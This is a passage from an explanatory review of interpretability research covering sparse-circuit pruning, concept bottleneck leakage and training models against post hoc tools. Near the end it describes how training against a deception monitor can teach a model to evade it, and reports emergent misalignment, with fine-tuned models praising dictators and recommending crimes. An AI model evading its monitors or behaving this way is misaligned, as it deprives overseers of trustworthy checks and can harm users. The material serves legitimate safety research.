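Even a very sparse model has too many connections to read at once. Leo Gao and colleagues therefore wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two next tokens, and searched for the smallest part of the model that could do each one. This search is post hoc because the model's weights stay fixed.

They call each neuron, attention channel, or point where a layer reads from or writes to a residual channel a node. Each nonzero weight between two nodes is an edge. Every node i gets a switch m_i, which is 1 if the node stays and 0 if it goes:

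x_i → m_i x_i + (1 − m_i) x̄_i

Here x_i is the node's activation and x̄_i is its average over the training data. Switching off a node therefore freezes it at a typical value, which is called mean ablation. The pruning procedure then searches for the switches that minimise

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where c sets how strongly it favours small circuits. An on/off switch has no useful derivative, so the procedure uses the derivative of a smooth curve as a substitute. It stops at a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

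The researchers pruned a sparse model and a dense model with about the same loss on the training data. Averaged over the tasks, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller at any given task loss. Both models were pruned the same way, so the difference must come from the models. The pruning method also affected circuit size. Choosing nodes with a simpler attribution score instead of learning the switches produced much larger circuits at every level of loss.

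Two ablation tests supported the circuits. The model could still do the task when every node outside a circuit was frozen at its average activation, and its performance was severely damaged when only the circuit's nodes were removed. OpenAI's summary calls the quotation-mark circuit both sufficient and necessary, but the paper notes that mean ablation is an imperfect measure of faithfulness. The circuits did not fully pass causal scrubbing, a stricter test that replaces each supposedly irrelevant activation with real values from other inputs instead of a single average.

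### A circuit that closes quotation marks

The clearest published circuit matches a Python string's closing quotation mark, single or double, to its opening one. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps.

First, one neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.

Then an attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's output as its key and the second's as its value. The query is a positive constant, so the head attends to the opening mark rather than the text in between and copies the type of mark to the end of the string. If q · k is 5 at the opening mark and 0 at nine other tokens, the opening mark gets a weight of exp(5)/(exp(5) + 9), or about 94%. If its value is −1 for a single mark and the other values are near zero, the head outputs about −0.94, and the model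 predicts a single mark.

The researchers interpreted three of the circuits, which they picked because they looked simple. Each took a researcher about a day, including removing some unnecessary nodes by hand. They also counted the edges connecting each circuit's main components to the whole network, which indicates how hard the circuit would be to find without a task to guide the search.

| Task | How the model does it | Edges connecting the main components to the network |
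|---|---|---|
| Close a string | Finds the opening mark and copies its type | 41, of which the circuit uses 9 |
| Close a flat or nested list | Averages the number of open brackets and applies a threshold | 283, plus 1,217 for parts left out of the description |
| Tell whether a variable is a set or a string | Copies the variable's name to its definition, then copies the definition to where it is needed | 100 |

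They were optimistic about finding the first circuit without a task, but not the other two.

The list circuit provides the best evidence that a circuit can describe the full model. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the tokens so far. A second head treats a high average as a sign of a nested list. This suggests that the model should mistake some long nested lists for flat ones, because extra tokens lower the average. For example, if each open bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15, a nested list with two open brackets averages 0.2 after 10 tokens, and the model gets it right. After 20 tokens the average is 0.1, and the model should classify the list as flat.

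The full, unpruned model did make this mistake on long lists. An unmatched bracket in a code comment also made it treat a flat list as nested. The circuit let the researchers predict both errors on new inputs. Dense models of similar ability also made the long-list mistake.

### Whether the circuits are really in the model

Pruning is an optimisation that searches a huge number of switch settings for one that gives a low loss with few nodes. The objective doesn't require the remaining nodes to do what they did in the full model.

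Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, tested this on two-layer models trained on simple stories. He first repeated the main comparison, and the basic result mostly held up, though his models did not all have the same number of nonzero weights. The sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one on two pronoun tasks. On a third task, which involved telling questions from statements, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller.

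He then pruned a model for the nonsensical task of predicting "is" after a clause about a male character and "when" after a clause about a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The ordinary task of choosing "he" or "she" took about 10 nodes, so the real behaviour was easier to find. But the nonsensical task shows that a small, accurate circuit doesn't prove the model had been using it.

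In other cases, the circuit performed a real task differently from the model. One attention head in the full model attended strongly to the character's name. In the pruned circuit, it attended equally to all the tokens, which gave the right answer only because the remaining values were close to zero everywhere except at the name. Some nodes also changed their meaning, including one that detected questions in the pruned model but not in the original.

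Drori's last test used sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The model can choose the pronoun by matching the first name's gender. But if the two characters always have opposite genders, choosing the opposite of the second name's gender works equally well. Drori pruned the model on these opposite-gender sentences 100 times with different random starts, and kept the 77 runs that reached a low enough loss. He then tested the circuits on sentences with two characters of the same gender. The full model was right on 81% of these, so it must mostly have used the first rule. Many of the circuits got nearly all of them wrong, because pruning had found the second rule.

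Normalisation was part of the problem here as well. Pruning removes most of what the nodes write to the residual stream, and the final normalisation then scales up whatever is left. A few nodes that contributed only slightly to the right answer can therefore seem to produce it alone. When Drori fixed the scaling at its original values, the circuits became much larger, and they generalised better in one model but worse in another.

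These results don't directly refute the OpenAI circuits. Drori switched nodes off by setting them to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but he later suspected that mean ablation would have been more faithful. With mean ablation, a circuit for choosing "he" or "she" took about 100 nodes. The list circuit has also passed a test on new inputs, where many of Drori's circuits failed. Drori blames the pruning algorithm, not the sparse training, and says someone should repeat the comparison of sparse and dense models with a better algorithm.

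A commenter on Drori's post who works on a related method had seen the same problem. With enough nodes to switch off, a search can find combinations whose effects cancel out to give the right answer. The commenter suggested letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to switch off, to maximize the loss. A circuit would then pass only if it worked regardless of what the rest of the network was doing.

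### Reading single weights without pruning

A different post hoc tool can show what the sparse weights contribute without circuit pruning. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether we can tell from a short description when a single weight matters.

They set one MLP weight to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then looked at those places and wrote candidate rules, such as "the token is a number between 200 and 209", in the form of short programs. To score a rule f, they measured the model's loss on the text under four conditions: with the weight intact (CE₀), with the weight removed (CE∅), with the weight restored only where the rule applies (CE_f), and with the weight restored only where it doesn't (CE_¬f). Then

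recovery = 1 − (CE_f − CE₀)/(CE∅ − CE₀)

inverse = 1 − (CE_¬f − CE₀)/(CE∅ − CE₀)

score = min(recovery, 1 − inverse)

For example, suppose that removing a weight raises the loss from 2.00 to 2.10. Restoring the weight where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.01, while restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.08. The recovery is 0.9, the inverse is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. A weight counted as interpretable if its rule scored at least 0.75 and applied to no more than half of the text. Without the second condition, a rule that applied everywhere would get a perfect score.

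The strictest version of the test scored each rule on ten further samples of text that the language model had not seen.

| Model | Passed on the text used to write the rule | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse story model | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense story model | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, a dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The two story models make the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training data. The sparse story model did less than twice as well as the dense one on the original text, but about six times as well on new text. Many of the rules for the dense models therefore described the original sample of text rather than the weight itself.

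This is the best evidence that sparse training makes a network easier to read, because the result can't come from a search for a small circuit. However, testing single weights favours sparse models, since single weights rarely matter much in a dense model. A dense model might do better if the test used groups of weights. Most of the nonzero weights in the sparse models also failed the test, and a rule about when a weight matters doesn't explain what the weight does in those cases.

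### Cost and scale

Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. This is partly because AI chips are fastest when they multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the circuits built for block multiplication are about 16 times as fast as the general-purpose ones that can handle scattered weights efficiently.

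For a fixed number of nonzero weights, making the model wider both lowered its loss and shrank its circuits. But the OpenAI researchers had trouble going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable, and they think such models are unlikely to ever match the most capable ones. They hope to reach the level of GPT-3, a model from 2020. In a post titled *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Leo Gao writes that having to train a new model is a downside, but that his team accepted it because the resulting circuits are so clean.

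Complex behaviour may need circuits too large for anyone to read. In a comment on Leo Gao's forum summary of the paper (2025), the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo noted that representing a model's high-level goals presumably takes far more than two neurons and two attention channels. According to the paper, circuits for complex behaviour would be extremely large, and people may need automated tools to make sense of them.

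### Bridges to an existing dense model

Most people who want to understand a model already have a dense one, and a new sparse model might do the same tasks differently. Gao and colleagues tried to address this problem by training a sparse model to match a particular dense model layer by layer. They placed a bridge before each attention and MLP layer. Each bridge has an encoder that translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder that translates the sparse model's activations into the dense model's.

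The training loss penalizes inaccurate translation. It also penalizes differences between the dense model's output and the output of hybrid runs, in which the computation starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other.

The researchers then used the sparse model to edit the dense one. They chose a channel in the sparse model that represented the type of quotation mark, and calculated how its activation a would change to a′ if a double mark became a single one. The bridge translated this into a change to the dense model's activations:

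change to the dense model = s × (a′ − a) × b

where b is the channel's row in the bridge and s, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second example, they edited a channel that shows whether a line of code should end in a colon. This worked too, but less strongly.

Both examples show that a readable channel in the sparse model can correspond to a direction in the dense model that affects its behaviour as expected. They don't show that the dense model computes the type of quotation mark with the same two neurons and attention head. The dense model might produce the same information in a completely different way, and the bridge would still map the channel to it. Training also rewards bridges whose translations the dense model can use, so some success was likely. The evidence comes from only two hand-picked channels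 in four-layer models, and the researchers call it preliminary.

A bridge works much like an SAE, except that its directions come from the channels of a working sparse model. That could be an advantage, because researchers can follow the connections between those channels. To test whether those connections match the dense model's, researchers would have to change an early step in both models and check whether the later steps change in the same way.

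The researchers suggest training bridged models on a narrow but important set of inputs, such as those related to deception or refusal. This would take less compute than training them to cover everything a large model does.

### Making attention sparse after training

Another approach is to start with a trained model and make it sparse. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, did this to the attention between tokens and left the weights dense. They added a gate to every possible link between two tokens, which opens with a probability that depends on the query and the key. Further training then minimised the expected number of open gates, subject to a limit on the loss:

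minimise Σ E[open gates] subject to CE ≤ τ

The procedure closes more gates while the cross-entropy loss is below the limit τ, and reduces the pressure to close them when the loss rises above it. The limit was set slightly above the original loss, at 3.50 compared with 3.48 for GPT-2 and 2.29 compared with 2.25 for OLMo-7B. GPT-2 ended up using 0.22% of its attention links and OLMo-7B 0.44%. OLMo-7B has 7 billion weights, far more than any of the weight-sparse models described above, and it kept most of its performance on a range of standard tests.

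Draye and colleagues then looked for circuits with activation patching, which replaces a component's activation with its value on an altered input and measures the effect on the answer. They ranked the components by importance and added them in that order until they had accounted for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. The sparse models needed up to 4 times fewer attention heads and up to 100 times fewer connections than the originals. In a copying task, the heads they kept showed the pattern already known to carry out copying in transformers.

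Ranking the components one by one leaves less room for the kind of cheating that Drori found, because it doesn't search for combinations that happen to work together. However, Draye and colleagues tried two ways of freezing the other components and reported whichever gave the smaller circuit. The smaller number of links in the circuits is also unsurprising, because the model keeps fewer than 1% of its attention links. The smaller number of heads is more informative, because the method did not remove any heads directly.

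Sparse attention makes it easier to find out how information gets from one token to another. It doesn't address polysemantic neurons, since the MLP layers remain dense. Barez and colleagues report that it reduces the number of components that carry the influence of one feature on another, which makes the resulting diagrams easier to analyse. The further training produces a new network, which may compute its answers differently from the original even where the outputs are nearly the same.

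Changing the network may be less necessary than these projects assume. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that circuits traced through a language model's MLP neurons are as sparse as circuits traced through SAE features. There is still a case for sparse training, because a circuit with few neurons can contain polysemantic ones. But to test whether a weight-sparse model is easier to read, it should be compared with a dense model studied using the best available post hoc method. Published comparisons have mostly used the same pruning or the same test of single weights on both models.

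## Concept bottleneck models checked for hidden information

Sparse training can leave a network with few enough parts to inspect, but someone still has to work out what each part represents. In a concept bottleneck model, people choose what certain units represent before training begins. If advocates of intrinsic interpretability are right about such designs, nobody should need a post hoc tool to study them.

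### Rudin's argument and a reply

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects to building an opaque model and then fitting a second model to explain it. The second model can't match the first perfectly, because if it did, people could use it instead. If it agrees with the original 90% of the time, a tenth of its explanations are wrong, and the user can't tell which.

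Two models can reach the same answers from different information, so even perfect agreement on the answers doesn't show that they use the same information. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple explanatory model that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through age and criminal history, which are correlated with it.

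She also disputes the assumption that interpretable models are less accurate. A list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as well as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 inputs. She writes that an interpretable model provides its own explanations, "which are faithful to what the model actually computes".

*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) replies that an approximate explanation can still teach us something, as simplified scientific models do. Oh distinguishes understanding a model from understanding what it predicts. In the main example, researchers trained networks to recognise type 2 diabetes in images of pancreas tissue and used attribution to see what the networks relied on. This led them to measure the distance between fat cells and clusters of hormone-producing cells, which was shorter in people with diabetes. That finding rests on the measurement,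 so it would stand even if the attribution scores described the networks badly.

This is a good defence of post hoc tools in science, but it doesn't answer Rudin, whose subject is decisions about people. A judge needs to know why the model gave its answer about a particular defendant, and can't run a follow-up experiment. Oh covers only models for scientific discovery and relies on a single case study. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) is closer to Rudin's subject, and defends the tools against critics who call them "fool's gold".

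### A layer of named concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, divided a network into two parts. The first part, g, turns the input x into a short vector with one number per concept. The second part, f, turns those numbers into a label:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

The label predictor f receives nothing else, so everything it uses has to pass through the concept units. Each training example needs the right concept values c as well as the right label y. This gives two losses: a concept loss L_C(ĉ, c) and a label loss L_Y(ŷ, y). Koh and colleagues combined them in three ways:

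- **Independent training** fits g to the true concepts and separately fits f to predict the label from the true concepts.
- **Sequential training** fits g first, and then fits f to g's predictions, including the wrong ones.
- **Joint training** fits both parts at once by minimising L_Y + λL_C, where λ sets how much the concepts count.

"Concept Bottleneck Models" tested the design on two tasks. One was to identify which of 200 bird species appeared in each of 11,788 photographs, using 112 yes-or-no concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. The other was to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs.

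| Model | Typical error in X-ray grade | Wrong species | Wrong bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (with a probe) |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by between two and seven percentage points. Koh and colleagues also trained linear probes, a post hoc tool, to find the same concepts in the ordinary network. The last column compares these probes with the bottleneck. The probes made almost three times as many mistakes, so the concepts were easier to read in a network built around them than in one searched for them after training.

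The bottleneck also made the bird models rely less on image backgrounds. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary network misidentified the species in 63% of test images, compared with 48–50% for the bottleneck models.

People can correct the model's concept predictions, which is the design's practical attraction. A radiologist who realises that a supposed bone spur is only a flaw in the image can change the value for that concept and let f recompute the grade. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing predicted concept values with the true ones from the dataset. On the X-rays, correcting two concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Corrections also helped on the birds, although a large improvement required correcting several groups of related concepts. These results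 are somewhat optimistic because the simulated expert never makes a mistake.

Koh and colleagues trained one X-ray model jointly with λ at 0.01 instead of 1, and giving it the true concept values made its grades slightly less accurate. If f had used each number only as an estimate of its concept, more accurate values should have helped.

### How a score can carry more than its concept

A concept unit usually outputs a probability, which can carry more information than a yes or no. Suppose that two equally common species both have red wings and share every other concept on the list. A label predictor that used only the true concepts would be right half the time. But g could give "wing is red" a score of 0.9 for the first species and 0.6 for the second. Both scores are above 0.5, so both count as a correct yes. The label predictor can exploit this leakage by setting a threshold at 0.75, which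 lets it name the species correctly every time.

Joint training rewards it. With the usual loss, the penalty is −ln of the probability that the model gave to the right answer:

- Scoring both species at 0.9 gives a concept loss of 0.11. The label predictor then has to guess, for a label loss of 0.69.
- Scoring them at 0.9 and 0.6 gives an average concept loss of (0.11 + 0.51)/2 = 0.31, and the label loss can fall almost to zero.

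Leakage therefore adds about 0.20λ to the total loss and removes up to 0.69, so it can lower the total for any λ below about 3.4. Koh and colleagues used a λ of 0.01 for the bird data, which makes the added loss negligible.

If an expert confirms that a bird of the second species has a red wing and sets the score to 1, the score is now above the threshold. The model then switches from the right species to the wrong one, even though the expert's correction was accurate.

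### Tests that exposed the leakage

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) looked for leakage by training X-ray models with only one of the ten concepts. They compared each model with an oracle that predicted the grade from the true value of the same concept. The oracle's typical error ranged from 0.59 to 0.80, depending on the concept. The jointly trained models had errors of only 0.44 to 0.50, almost as low as the 0.42 they reached with all ten concepts. No single concept contains that much information about the grade, so the unit must have carried much more information than the concept it was named for. The independent and sequential models had errors close to the oracle's.

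They also applied Integrated Gradients, a post hoc attribution method that averages derivatives along a path from a baseline input to the real one, to the bird models. They used it on f to see which concepts contributed to a species prediction. The jointly trained model's scores matched the oracle's poorly (R² = 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match), and the sequential model's matched somewhat better (0.47). They then used it on g to see which pixels contributed to a concept prediction. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and none of three attribution methods highlighted the leg for "leg colour".

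The pixel maps are the weaker evidence. Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing attribution methods may not suit concept layers, and Rudin notes that such maps can look nearly identical for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute". The independent model also produced whole-bird maps, even though its concept predictor never saw a species label in training. The dataset may be partly responsible, because Koh and colleagues had given every bird of a species the same concept values. The concept predictor can therefore get leg colour right by recognising the species from any part of the bird's body. The leg-colour unit would then mean "looks like a species with legs of this colour". This is a different problem from leakage, but it would also mislead anyone who trusted the unit's name.

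Sequential training can also leak hidden information, even though g is finished before f exists. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) showed this in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. They used images of handwritten digits and two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", but removed every 4 and 5 from the data, so the right value of both concepts was always no. They trained g on these concepts, froze it, and trained a classifier to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two scores. Half the digits were odd, so the classifier should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

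This classifier was in effect a post hoc probe. It worked because a concept score depends on how far an image lies from the boundary that g learned, and that distance carries some information about the digit's general shape. The extra information was where someone reading the model as intended wouldn't look, as were the features that survived in SoLU's small activations.

Mahinpei and colleagues then tested whether each concept unit held information only about its own concept. They built an artificial dataset with three unrelated concepts, jointly trained a model with one unit per concept, and tried to predict every concept from every unit. The score was the chance that a random positive example ranks above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing. Predictions of the other units' concepts scored between 0.63 and 0.67. When the researchers left the third concept out of the model, the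 other two units predicted it with a score of about 0.75. Concept whitening, an intrinsic method that Rudin helped to develop, did no better on a similar test. It makes the concept units uncorrelated, but Mahinpei and colleagues could still predict any of three concepts from any of the units' underlying representations.

### Yes-or-no concepts and side channels

An obvious remedy is to round the scores, so that f receives only 0 or 1. The 0.6 and the 0.9 both become 1, which removes the code. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) compared such "hard" models with the usual "soft" ones. It counted a photograph as correct only if all 112 concepts were right, a stricter measure of concept accuracy than the one Koh and colleagues used.

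| Bird model | All concepts right | Species right |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, sequential | 46.1% | 73.9% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.01) | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The soft joint model named the species correctly in 82% of photographs but got every concept right in only 0.1%. Koh and colleagues' joint bird model, trained with the same λ, had an average concept error of 3.1%. With 112 concepts, even that low rate amounts to an average of three or four wrong concepts per photograph.

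The plain hard model was less accurate because it predicted each concept separately and couldn't learn that some concepts exclude each other. Havasi and colleagues fixed this with an autoregressive predictor, which predicts the concepts in order, using its earlier predictions for each new one. This closed nearly all of the accuracy gap, but training on the bird data took about 4.6 hours, compared with 2.1 for the plain hard model and 0.9 for the soft models.

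Correcting concepts by hand improved the hard models but made the soft sequential and joint models worse. These soft models still made mistakes even with all the true concepts. Koh and colleagues had found corrections useful in sequential models, so the size of the problem probably depends on details such as how a correction enters the network.

Rounding doesn't help if the list of concepts is too short to determine the label. Havasi and colleagues therefore added a side channel, a set of extra, unnamed yes-or-no units that learn whatever else the label predictor needs. Koh and colleagues had warned against this. If the side channel also carries information about wing colour, changing the wing-colour unit no longer shows what the model would do with a different wing colour. In Havasi and colleagues' tests, this mostly didn't happen. They compared side-channel models trained on only some of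 the named concepts with a model trained on the full list. Corrections worked just as well in the side-channel models on a task using hospital patients' vital signs. On the birds, corrections were less effective only in models trained with one or two groups of concepts.

The side channel also makes it possible to estimate how much the named concepts leave out:

C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x)

Here I is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. If the concepts contain 1.5 bits about the label, and the concepts and the image together contain 2 bits, then C is 0.75. Users can't read the remaining quarter of the information, but they know it exists and can run the model without the side channel when they need a complete explanation.

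Even hard concepts can carry more information than people expect. Mahinpei and colleagues divided images of digits using random, meaningless boundaries. A classifier given only which side of 100 such boundaries an image fell on could tell odd digits from even ones 78% of the time, and 92% of the time with soft scores. A long list of concepts can therefore predict a label well even if none of them is related to it.

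### Concept bottlenecks in language models

A language model with a concept bottleneck needs a side channel to write text, because no list of named concepts is long enough to predict every next word. Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, built such a model from Llama 3 8B, a model with 8 billion weights. They placed a layer of unnamed units beside a layer of concept units and used both to predict the next token. Training could then route everything through the unnamed units and leave the concept units with no influence.

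To prevent this, they trained a linear classifier to predict the concepts from the unnamed layer, and at the same time trained that layer to make the classifier's predictions uninformative. They then set one concept unit to a high value and the others to zero to test whether the units controlled the text. A separate classifier judged whether the resulting text was about the chosen topic.

| Dataset | Topic detected, without / with the extra training | Text on the chosen topic, without / with the extra training |
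|---|---|---|
| News (4 topics) | 94.2% / 94.4% | 52% / 85% |
| Encyclopedia entries (14 topics) | 99.3% / 99.2% | 21% / 76% |

The intervention showed that one version made little use of the concept units when generating text. Measuring the units' accuracy would not have shown this, because they detected topics equally well in both versions.

Sun and colleagues measured the loss of fluency by perplexity, or how poorly another language model predicts the text. Perplexity hardly changed on three of the four datasets, but on short film reviews it rose from 59 to 116, compared with 85 for an ordinary fine-tuned model. They consider such differences unimportant because badly broken text scores around 500.

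The classifier in this method is a linear probe and is part of the training loss, so another linear probe's failure to find the concepts in the unnamed layer would be weak evidence that they are absent. A more flexible probe would be a fairer test. The steering experiment is also fairer, because the model isn't directly trained to succeed at it.

Sun and colleagues also built a version that classifies text, in which the labels may leak into the concepts through the training data. An automatic step sets a concept's target to zero whenever the concept belongs to a different class from the text. A positive restaurant review would get a zero for "overpriced" even if it complained about the prices. This step raised accuracy by about 3.5 points, to the level of ordinary models, but it trains the units on the label as well as the concepts.

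One of their own experiments gives some idea of how much this matters. When they deleted the "overpriced" unit, the classification of 2,726 reviews changed from negative to positive. According to a separate language model, 79% of those reviews clearly complained about the price. In the rest, either that model missed the complaint or the unit responded to something else, such as a generally negative tone. *Concept Layers* (2025) raises a more practical limitation, that these models are tied to particular tasks and depend on another language model to propose the concepts.

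### Measuring leakage

Researchers are still finding leakage in ordinary concept bottleneck models. *Chat-CBM* (2025) reports a dataset on which these models were highly accurate, but correcting their predicted concepts by hand had no useful effect. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that leakage follows from the design, because training a unit to predict a concept doesn't stop it from representing other things. They add a loss term that penalises any information in a unit beyond its concept.

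Leakage doesn't lower a model's accuracy, so finding it takes a separate measurement. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) sorts the concepts from least to most correlated with the label, then scores leakage by adding up any advantage the learned concepts have over the true ones in predicting the label. A score of zero means the learned concepts never did better. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, estimate the extra information directly. Their measure behaved as expected on synthetic data, but its stability depended on the classifier used for the estimate, and they leave real datasets mostly to future work.

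*Measuring What Matters* (2026) compared four designs by how much more the predicted concepts revealed about the label than the true concepts did. The standard bottleneck model scored 0.052. Two newer designs leaked about twice as much, at 0.098 and 0.108. An energy-based design had the lowest score, 0.002, but only because it predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. The comparison used one training run per design, so the exact ranking could change with more runs.

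### Interpretable by design, with a check

Rudin's claim holds for only one of the two parts of a concept bottleneck model. The label predictor uses only the concept scores, and in Koh and colleagues' bird models it is a single linear layer that anyone can inspect. But the concept predictor, which determines what the scores mean, is a deep image network as opaque as any other. Rudin could fairly reply that such a model is only partly interpretable, since she describes a range from fully transparent models to lightly constrained ones. Her three-rule list avoids this problem because nobody has to infer what "age" represents. When a network computes a concept, we need evidence that the score represents what its name says, and neither label accuracy nor average concept accuracy provides it.

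The design does make that evidence easier to get. A bottleneck model comes with a short list of scores, each with a stated meaning and true values to compare it with, whereas in an ordinary network a researcher first has to discover what a unit represents. The researcher can then use a probe to test whether a score contains anything extra, and correct the score to test whether it affects the answer as its name implies. The first test isn't enough, because a concept can pass it and still have no effect on the prediction, as the energy-based model shows. The second test matters more for a radiologist who plans to correct the model by hand, and it requires only some X-rays that weren't used in training and whose concepts are known.

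## Using what a post hoc tool finds to change training

The argument that intrinsic and post hoc tools are compatible depends on the assumption that training takes no account of the tool later used to study the network. Researchers now deliberately break that assumption by using a probe or an SAE to find something in a trained model, then training the model further to change it. The tool still runs on the new model, so this is consistent with Casper's claim that almost no pairs of tools conflict, if "conflict" means that one of them stops working. But the tool may no longer be an independent check.

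### When the reading enters the loss

Suppose that a post hoc tool's reading, E, scores how strongly a model represents something unwanted, such as an intention to deceive. A developer could scale it by λ and add it to the training loss:

L = L_task + λE

If training lowers the score E, the model may have changed as the developer wanted, or the tool may no longer detect the problem. Training against a monitor can teach a model to evade it, so a low score doesn't show which happened.

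A tool kept out of training might. Say the developer thinks there is a 70% chance that training will remove the problem and a 30% chance that it will only lower the score. A low score afterwards leaves those odds where they were. The developer then runs a second tool, which finds the problem in 80% of the models that have it and gives a false alarm in 5% of those that don't. If this tool finds nothing, the chance that the problem has gone is

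0.7 × 0.95 / (0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.2) ≈ 92%

This depends on the second tool still working after the training that made the first one fail. If that training also weakened the second tool, so that it could find the problem in only 10% of the models that have it, a clean result would raise the developer's confidence from 70% to just 71%.

### Fitting a model to an existing SAE

The mildest way to train with a post hoc tool is to adjust the model to reduce the effect of an SAE's approximation errors, rather than to target unwanted behaviour. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) cites an experiment that shows how large the effect of these errors can be. When activations in GPT-4 were replaced with an SAE's reconstructions, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with a tenth of the computation. Most researchers have tried to close this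 gap by improving the SAE, but Chen and colleagues kept the SAE fixed and changed the model around it.

They inserted the SAE after one layer, so that later layers received its reconstruction instead of the real activations. They then added a small correction to each weight matrix W in the layers they were adapting:

W → W + AB

Training adjusted only A and B, to bring the model's next-token probabilities with the SAE in place closer to the original model's. A and B are thin matrices with few entries, so training them takes much less compute than retraining W.

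On Google's Gemma 2 models, with up to 27 billion weights, this closed 30% to 55% of the loss gap. It also helped when several SAEs were in place at once, a setup useful for tracing how features in one layer affect features in another. With seven SAEs in Llama 3.1 8B, the loss fell from 7.83 to 2.78.

Training optimised directly for better predictions with the SAE in place, so measures it didn't optimise for are more informative. Chen and colleagues used several such measures from SAEBench, a public benchmark, on the smallest Gemma model.

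| Measure | Original model | Adapted model |
|---|---|---|
| Removing a misleading correlation by deleting features (best score) | 0.448 | 0.526 |
| Affecting one class without affecting others (best score) | 0.372 | 0.412 |
| Predicting a concept from a single feature | 0.732 | 0.760 |
| Interpretability of features, as judged by a language model | 0.832 | 0.830 |
| One feature absorbing another (lower is better) | 0.205 | 0.210 |

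The features became more useful for separating and removing concepts, but no easier to interpret. In the experiments on Gemma models of different sizes, interpretability couldn't have changed, because Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers after the SAE. The SAE received the same activations as before and produced the same output. The later layers became better at using that output, and adapting only the first layer after the SAE achieved 88% of the improvement from adapting all of them.

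Steering also improved. Amplifying a feature for Donald Trump made text about him more likely in both models, but the increase was 2.5 points larger in the adapted one, on a scale where the original likelihoods ran from 0 to 100. The advantage was less than one point for each of the other three features the researchers tried. Performance on general tests changed little with the SAE removed, although the 9-billion-weight model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 70.0 to 68.8.

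Researchers can still use an SAE to check most things after the model has adapted to it, because the training didn't reward the model for a low reading on any particular feature. The main drawback is that they are now studying a slightly different model. Chen and colleagues reply that inserting an SAE already alters the model, and that their version behaves more like the original. They haven't yet shown that adapting the model leads to more faithful circuits.

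### Removing a concept during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset, and the model sometimes learns more from it than the developer intended. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. Nadaf (2026) recounts in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the models began to praise dictators and recommend crimes when asked about unrelated topics. This effect, called emergent misalignment, largely disappeared when the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code alone can't explain it.

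Casademunt and colleagues developed concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT) in the same year to control which lesson a model learns. It combines the two kinds of tool in sequence:

1. Researchers train an SAE on the model's activations, read what its directions seem to represent, and pick out the unwanted ones.
2. They fine-tune the model while removing those directions from its activations each time it processes an example.

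If the columns of V are the unwanted directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, the second step replaces each activation vector a with

a − VVᵀa

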